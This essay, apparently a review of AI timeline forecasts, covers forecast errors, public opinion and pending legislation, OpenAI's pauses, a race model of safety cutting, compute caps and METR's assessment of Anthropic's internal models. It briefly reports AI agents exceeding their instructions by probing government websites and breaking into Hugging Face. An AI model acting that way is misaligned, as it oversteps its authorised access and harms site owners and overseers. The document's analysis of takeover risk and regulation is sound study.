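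The two mistakes are easiest to separate in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that computing power had grown mostly as they predicted, so the slower-than-predicted progress in capabilities means they overestimated what that computing power would yield. The largest training run may be an exception. Their best guess is that no company carried out a run much bigger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, but they are very unsure because developers keep these figures secret. If they are right, companies had the expected computing power but used more of it than predicted for other things.

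In the tournament, superforecasters underestimated both spending and capabilities, but their error about the cost of the largest training run explains little of their error about capabilities. On Epoch AI's trend, a $60 million run in 2023 would lead to one of about $144 million in 2024, roughly four times the superforecasters' forecast. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a fourfold difference equals about seven months of growth. Someone who thought AI had a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would hardly change that estimate if they learned that AI was seven months further along.

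Cotra's error about algorithms is harder to classify, because developers pay for the experiments that improve algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, research compute must grow about 3.2-fold a year for algorithms to improve threefold a year, but only about 1.3-fold for the 1.3-fold improvement that Cotra expected. If that model is right, most of her apparent error about yield was an error about spending on experiments, which her forecast of spending on the largest training run didn't cover. If better algorithms came mainly from good ideas that needed few experiments, she did misjudge the yield.

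Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, ten times what it cost to train Grok 4. Neither Cotra nor the tournament's participants forecast this total, so we can't tell from their records whether they would have foreseen it. Financial analysts do forecast total investment, and their forecasts for 2026 were also too low.

Todd's benchmark forecasts and the AI Digest survey can't separate the two mistakes, because neither included a forecast of investment. A future tournament could separate them by asking people to forecast AI's capabilities at several given levels of research spending. For now, the revenue forecasts are the best evidence that yield can surprise people by itself. The AI Digest respondents were nearly right about most benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue, so they mainly misjudged how much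 customers would pay for the capabilities they had foreseen.

### What a short record says about a distant date

Early scoring tends to expose forecasts that were too slow before those that were too fast. A 2022 prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 was proved wrong in 2025, but a prediction that AI would replace most lawyers by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and the Olympiad question is among them only because AI succeeded so soon. But this doesn't explain away the superforecasters' poor record. The other three AI tests were about scores rather than dates, and superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 12%, compared with the experts' 30%.

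Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their good results are weak evidence of how well AI researchers or forecasters in general predict. Todd and the *AI 2027* group scored their own predictions, which makes it easier to be lenient, although both reported errors they had made.

Several correct forecasts may also count as little more than one piece of evidence, because a single burst of progress can raise every benchmark score at once. Suppose a reader trusts the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally at first. If the three benchmarks were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 17 to 1, and the reader should put 95% of their trust in the experts. If all three reflected the same advance, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to 1, and the reader's trust in the experts should be 71%. The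 right figure is probably closer to 71%, since all three benchmarks measured what language models could do.

Good results over a few years have misled people before. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the forecasts that AI researchers made in AI Impacts' surveys. By his count in 2023, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which looks like excellent judgement. The 2022 respondents, chosen in the same way, were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached. ChatGPT achieved five of these within about three months of the survey, although the median forecasts for them were four to ten years.

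Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever waiting time sounds reasonable, regardless of the year in which they are asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Someone who habitually answers "about six years" will look impressive if the milestone happens to be six years away, but foolish if AI reaches it in three months.

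Forecasters with good short-term records also disagreed about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

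Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which gave extrapolation some advantage. Still, a forecaster who expects progress to depart from its recent trend over the next year or two should have a specific reason, such as a change in spending.

For more distant dates, an 18-month record mainly helps to estimate the current speed of progress. If someone in 2025 thought transformative AI was five years away, but progress has since run at 75% of the pace they assumed, the wait becomes 6.7 years. But this correction assumes they were right about how much progress transformative AI requires. If it requires twice as much, the wait at the same pace is more than 13 years, even though their forecasts for the first 18 months would have been exactly as accurate.

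## Do public attention and competition speed AI up or slow it down?

So far, public attention and competition have probably brought transformative AI closer. They have drawn in customers, money and staff, while the two training pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 lasted less than four weeks in total. That could change, because most Americans now think AI is developing too fast and Congress is considering bills that would let the government slow it down. Many forecasts leave out this possibility.

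### Customers, investors, recruits and rivals

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, customers have probably been the most important link between attention and investment. Their payments cover part of what the leading developers spend on computing power and help the developers raise the rest.

It is hard to tell how much spending would have grown without ChatGPT. The cost of frontier training runs had been rising fast for six years before most people had heard of language models. But Google could easily afford a $60 million training run without public interest, whereas cloud companies would struggle to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars they now invest each year to their shareholders if they had no paying customers. If public attention has doubled the leading developers' computing power, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that it has brought a given capability forward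 by about six months.

Hiring more researchers matters less. In the version of that model that includes staff, doubling the number of researchers saves about two and a half months, if the new ones are as good as the existing ones.

Attention also attracts new companies. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by March 2025 it owned the leading AI supercomputer. A new company adds to total investment, but it competes for the same scarce chips and researchers as its rivals. It could delay the first transformative AI by taking chips from the company closest to building it.

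If a forecast already includes rising investment, as Davidson's does with its "wake-up", forecasters shouldn't move its date earlier again because AI is in the news. Most models leave out the ways attention slows AI down, so forecasters need to account for those separately.

### From public worry to slower development

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The survey had 2,140 respondents, and its margin of error of 2.9 points is too small to put the overall majority in doubt. But during the interviews, held from 24 to 28 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, and the news may have raised the 64%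 figure.

The majority may not want strict limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but about half say the same about promoting innovation. President Trump opposes a slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" while it leads China.

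Opposition to data centres could slow AI even without a national policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. If opposition held the growth of a company's computing power to threefold a year instead of fourfold, progress would slow by about a fifth, and a capability three years away would take 3.8 years. A single refused permit would have much less effect, because the company could build somewhere else.

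Lawsuits could also slow AI development. California sued OpenAI in November after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI spends billions on research each year, so damages would have to be enormous to change its budget. A court order restricting how it trains or tests models could have a larger effect.

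Congress has been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the floor of the House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three stronger proposals that were pending in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

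| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Date it would affect most directly |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Release, if the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development | First existence, as well as internal use and release |

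Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of the act's measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That is eight months after Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder and 18 months before Lifland's, so the law matters much less to someone who shares Kokotajlo's view than to someone who shares Lifland's.

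The administration can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits may not slow development much by themselves, but they would make it easier to enforce a limit later.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that point. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, so public pressure may have played only a small part in the decision. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources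 towards safety.

The second pause, in September, lasted eleven days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". That decision delayed the public release of a model that already existed.

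A permanent cost can delay AI by more than a short pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes new checks that take about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research and its computing power otherwise quadrupled every year, the delay would be

ln(1.2) / ln(4) ≈ 0.13 years

or about seven weeks, nearly twice the length of the two pauses combined.

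One company's pause delays the industry by no more than that company's lead. If the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for five months, the rival reaches the same point first, two months later than the leader would have. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping altogether. Yet by September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown. A company may be unwilling to slow down alone even if it sincerely wants the whole industry to do so.

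### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this reluctance can be dangerous. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

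A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

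s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity (e = 1) where the largest possible capability gap counts twice as much as dropping all precautions (μ = 2).

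| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals increases the danger because a leader that sees another team close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

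The model doesn't include time, so we can't use it to work out whether competition makes AI arrive sooner. The score determines who wins but not when, and teams can't raise it by spending more. If a higher winning score meant an earlier date, AI would arrive sooner with five teams than with two, because the best of five is likely to be more capable and every team would take fewer precautions. But in the model, each new team adds its own capability without taking resources from the others, whereas real companies have to share a limited supply of chips.

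The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But an accident can delay a company too, by leading to a pause or a new law. A company that expected this would have a selfish reason to be careful, which the model leaves out.

The result about information seems to favour secrecy between companies. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust teams need in order to agree on a slower, safer race.

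### How much delay would a limit bring?

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post, mentions taxes on tokens (the units of text that models process), bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training. A token tax would reduce what customers buy, and a ban would limit new computing power. A pause would stop training but might let companies keep buying chips.

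*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the clearest recent estimate of how much a cap on computing power would slow AI down. It proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

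A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, so the cap reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If total computing power quadruples every year, Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a delay of

ln(64 / 15) / ln(4) ≈ 1.05 years

This is only a rough check, because their model leaves out AI speeding up its own research. If total computing power only doubled each year, the delay would be about 2.1 years. Lowering the cap from 15% to 10% would add three and a half months to the delay if computing power quadrupled each year, or seven months if it doubled.

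*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut in computing power and assumes that a developer can always build on its earlier training. The real delay could be longer, because some capabilities may require training a new kind of model from scratch.

The delay could also be shorter, because companies would use the freed computing power to serve customers and could spend the revenue on more chips. They might also cheat. A longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that basic audits would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. If a company could hide 6% of its computing power, it would have 21% for capability research instead of 15%, and the calculated delay would fall from about twelve and a half months to under ten.

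A cap in the United States would delay the world's first transformative AI only until a developer elsewhere builds it. AI Futures Project argues that US limits would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That seems plausible while Chinese companies depend on American work, but a long slowdown would give them time to become less dependent.

A long pause can also make later progress faster. The group's own *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress while continuing to accumulate chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal broke down, companies would resume with far more computing power. It uses AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033, three years into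 the pause, computing power would have grown about a hundredfold, and an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. It would start three years later than without the pause but end only about two years later.

### Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

Many forecasts give the date on which AI would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland's August medians assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, and AI Impacts asks its survey respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Such forecasts are conditional. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely each kind of slowdown is, work out the forecast for each case and average them:

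P(arrival by a date) = sum over all cases of P(case) × P(arrival by that date in that case)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of no slowdown, a 30% chance of a one-year halt and a 10% chance of a three-year halt, with either halt starting in January 2028. The three cases are the same until then. After that, a halt shifts the rest of the forecast curve later by one or three years.

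| Chance of arrival by the end of | No slowdown | One-year halt | Three-year halt | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 2029 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 29% |
| 2030 | 50% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 60% | 50% | 22% | 53% |
| 2032 | 68% | 60% | 36% | 62% |

The median moves from the end of 2030 to about September 2031. A cap like Larsen and Dean's slows research without stopping it, so the forecaster would stretch the curve instead of shifting it.

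Estimating the probabilities is much harder than calculating the average. A slowdown is more likely if AI improves quickly and causes alarming incidents, as it did in the summer of 2026. Forecasters should therefore give slowdowns more weight in the scenarios where transformative AI would otherwise arrive soonest, which lowers the chance of very early dates. But very fast progress would also leave governments little time to react.

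Some forecasts don't need this correction. Forecasters answering a Metaculus question simply predict a date, so they should already have allowed for laws and pauses. Sarma and colleagues recommend publishing separate forecasts for different policies and levels of investment, because a government can't learn from a single probability how much its decisions would change the outcome.

### Does investment show what companies believe?

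AI spending is much larger now than in earlier booms. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, less than a hundredth of what large technology firms now put into AI infrastructure in a year. Some people treat the scale of this spending as evidence that companies expect transformative AI soon, but Sarma and colleagues add that it may partly reflect how much money a few companies have and how few other attractive investments they can find. Cloud companies can also profit from renting out chips even if transformative AI is decades away.

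Heavy spending on AI is weaker evidence that transformative AI is close if companies would be likely to spend as much anyway. Suppose a reader sees a 30% chance that transformative AI is less than five years away. If it is, the chance that companies spend this heavily is 90%. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because companies fear losing to a rival. Seeing the spending should then raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%. If fear made heavy spending 90% likely in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30%.

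OpenAI stopped some training while Anthropic carried on. These pauses are weak evidence that fear of rivals isn't the only influence on how fast a company develops AI, and a longer pause would be stronger evidence.

Investment also causes progress, and a forecaster can easily count it twice. Suppose her model gives 2033 with last year's budgets and 2031 with this year's, while a leading company expects 2029. She might move her date to 2031 because of the money, and then earlier again because the company seems so confident. But the company's forecast probably relies on the same budgets, so she should compare its 2029 with her 2031. Only that two-year gap could reflect something the company knows and she doesn't, such as the results of unreleased models. It could also reflect optimism that helps the company raise money.

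### Forecasts that influence what they predict

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The semiconductor industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies and governments coordinate their investments.

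There is less evidence that AI forecasts have attracted money in this way. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* had spread much further than its authors expected, but that doesn't show it persuaded investors. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, before the scenario came out.

Forecasts from AI companies are more likely than other forecasts to attract investment, because investors care what a company expects to build. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. If such a prediction brings in money for chips, it becomes somewhat more likely to come true. A correct prediction is then weaker evidence that the company understood AI progress beforehand, because it came true partly as a result of being made.

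A forecast can also lead people to prevent or delay the event it predicts. If a forecast of transformative AI in 2028 persuades governments to impose a two-year pause and the technology arrives in 2030, the forecast will look two years too early, even though it may have been right about how fast development would have gone without the pause. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating beforehand whether their dates assume a slowdown.

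## How far ahead of the public are the companies' unreleased systems?

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic's staff had models that were on average about two months of progress ahead of the best public one. In the spring, the public waited almost four months for a model the staff already had. A forecaster who extends a trend in public models to predict when a system will first exist should move the date earlier by about the length of this gap. Insiders' knowledge of the speed of progress can matter more than the gap itself. After METR studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier by roughly a year or more.

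### Guesses, past delays and index points

Kokotajlo's estimate has the widest range. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025, he guessed that developers usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He gave no calculation, but the guess seems reasonable for earlier years, judging by two OpenAI models. Buck and Anders report in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the research group Redwood Research, that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months.

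Both delays are counted from an early point in development. GPT-4 still needed more training and testing after pretraining, and the ten months for o1 begin in November 2023, when the project behind it already existed under the name Q*. OpenAI probably held the finished models for less time than these figures suggest.

Buck's median guess was that joining a frontier AI company would teach him as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. That includes what he would learn about safety methods and company politics as well as capabilities. He is unusually well connected, so the figure would probably be higher for someone who relies on published news.

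The best recent evidence is a METR chart that shows dates and scores for Anthropic's internal and public models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare internal and public capabilities on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by about 5 points on average. One variant of the calculation gave 4.5 points, and another, which allowed for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable, gave 5.4.

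Converting points into months requires a growth rate on the same scale. Anthropic calculates AECI itself, so a point may not mean the same as a point on Epoch AI's public index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which makes the average lead

5 / 29 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months

Before October 2025, the index was rising by only about 15 points a year, and at that rate the same lead would have equaled four months of progress.

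The lead was larger in the spring, when the public waited fifteen weeks for a Mythos-class model. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held it back until its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Later gaps look smaller. On METR's chart, two unreleased models score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which dprkay converts to three weeks of progress.

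According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), Model 4, the newest unreleased model on the chart, finished training in September or October and scored 178.6. The public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. The 4.1-point difference puts Model 4 about seven weeks ahead.

| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guess, 2025 | First existence to announcement | 3–9 months |
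| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date of the project to release | 10 months |
| Buck's guess | Everything an insider learns early | 2.5 months |
| Mythos class, 2026 | Staff access to public release | 3.5 months |
| Brinton's average for Anthropic, 2026 | Lead in index points, converted at the recent pace | 2.1 months |

Two to four months is therefore a fair estimate for Anthropic in 2026. METR dates internal models from the day most employees could use them, so the capability itself is somewhat older. People may also know about a model long before they can use it. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that an unreleased system, Model 2, was better than its best public model, as Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

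METR's chart covers only Anthropic, but the first transformative AI could come from any developer. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far the best internal model at any company is ahead of the best public model from any company. In September, this gap was larger than the chart suggests if OpenAI or Google had a stronger unreleased model than Anthropic's, and smaller if one of them had already released a model better than Opus 5.5.

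### The same delay hides more as progress speeds up

At the pace of progress before October 2025, a two-month delay put internal models about 2.5 AECI points ahead of public ones. At the recent pace, the gap is almost 5 points, and it would be almost 10 if progress doubled in speed again. The gap in time horizons also grows as progress speeds up. With a four-month delay, internal models can complete tasks twice as long as public models can if time horizons double every four months, and 16 times as long if they double every month.

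The delay may also grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public release takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research. A company has to build safeguards and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and train the model for uses such as designing slides. A company whose models are rapidly improving their successors may decide to put this effort into research instead. It may also worry that each release will provoke the public or the government. Kokotajlo expected company leaders to keep human-level AI secret for similar reasons, and for fear that rivals would race harder to catch up.

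Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some employees at both companies fear their unreleased models are too powerful ever to release.

But companies also need revenue, and a company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to release a better one. Buck and Anders thought this pressure would shorten delays until one company got so far ahead that it no longer had to worry about competitors. Anthropic's commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power add to the pressure to sell the models it has. A forecaster could reasonably expect a gap of a few months to last while several companies have similarly capable models, and a much longer one if AI research at one of them speeds up sharply.

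### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a company's unreleased systems so far. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures for training compute and staff numbers, and forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

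METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that member's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that somebody can check. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

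AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

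Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The later internal models make this harder to believe, because they keep improving faster than the old trend. A jump may still explain some of the change, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data well.

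METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the main reason for the acceleration.

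### How much must AI be helping?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. For the total to double, they must improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of the progress, or two and a half times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

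Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour:

speed-up of algorithms = √(speed-up of labour)

A speed-up of two to three times therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra thinks it may take about ten times as much labour after several months of faster progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

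The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because employees find it hard to judge their own speed-up. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that such answers are often badly calibrated.

If METR is right about the cause, computing power does not limit algorithmic progress as strictly as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest versions of that assumption, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He substantially changed his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating afterwards.

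### The evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but warned that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

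METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but could not because Anthropic withdrew from that part of the study halfway through.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report give some idea of how much a redaction can hide. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

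Anthropic has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it meets if it sees AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. In a securities filing in the first week of November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

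Earlier public information was consistent with METR's findings. Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz argues that people who were shocked by METR's findings had paid too little attention to what the companies had already said. METR's assessment was useful partly because it confirmed Anthropic's own account, which outsiders had some reason to distrust while the company was preparing to sell shares.

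Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain the doubling without AI doing research. In a November 2026 entry on METR's findings in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

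This would fit METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026, but the evidence for that view is mostly secret. The disagreement matters because the gains from a new training method eventually run out, while AI that speeds up AI research could make progress faster and faster.

### A forecast that moved by a year or more

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They took METR's findings to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is close to what a simple calculation gives if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

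2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of their own models. They estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now all expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

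They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution to software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
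| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because the model also accounts for further automation. The model gave a later date when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because most runs that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than that.

The first method in the table gives a date in 2027 even if progress does not accelerate any further. So if nostalgebraist is right about the cause, a Superhuman AI Researcher could still arrive soon, though there would be less reason to expect the next steps to come quickly.

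Evidence about unreleased models moved the forecast by a year, even though those models are only a few months ahead. Such evidence can move a forecast by more than the models' lead if it also shows that progress is faster than assumed. Suppose some capability requires a score 30 points above the best public model's. At 15 points a year, the wait is two years. If an internal model is already 5 points ahead, the wait is four months shorter. If scores are instead rising by 29 points a year, the wait is almost a year shorter, even without any internal lead.

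How much METR's estimate should change a reader's view depends on how much they trusted the old model. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a doubling if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7, and a 20% chance of reporting one by mistake if it were smaller. A reader who had put the chance of a contribution of at least 1.7 at 4% should then raise it to only 14%. But a reader who thought the model might well be wrong, and started at 20%, should move to 50%. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate leaves out this calculation, because it treats the estimate as true.

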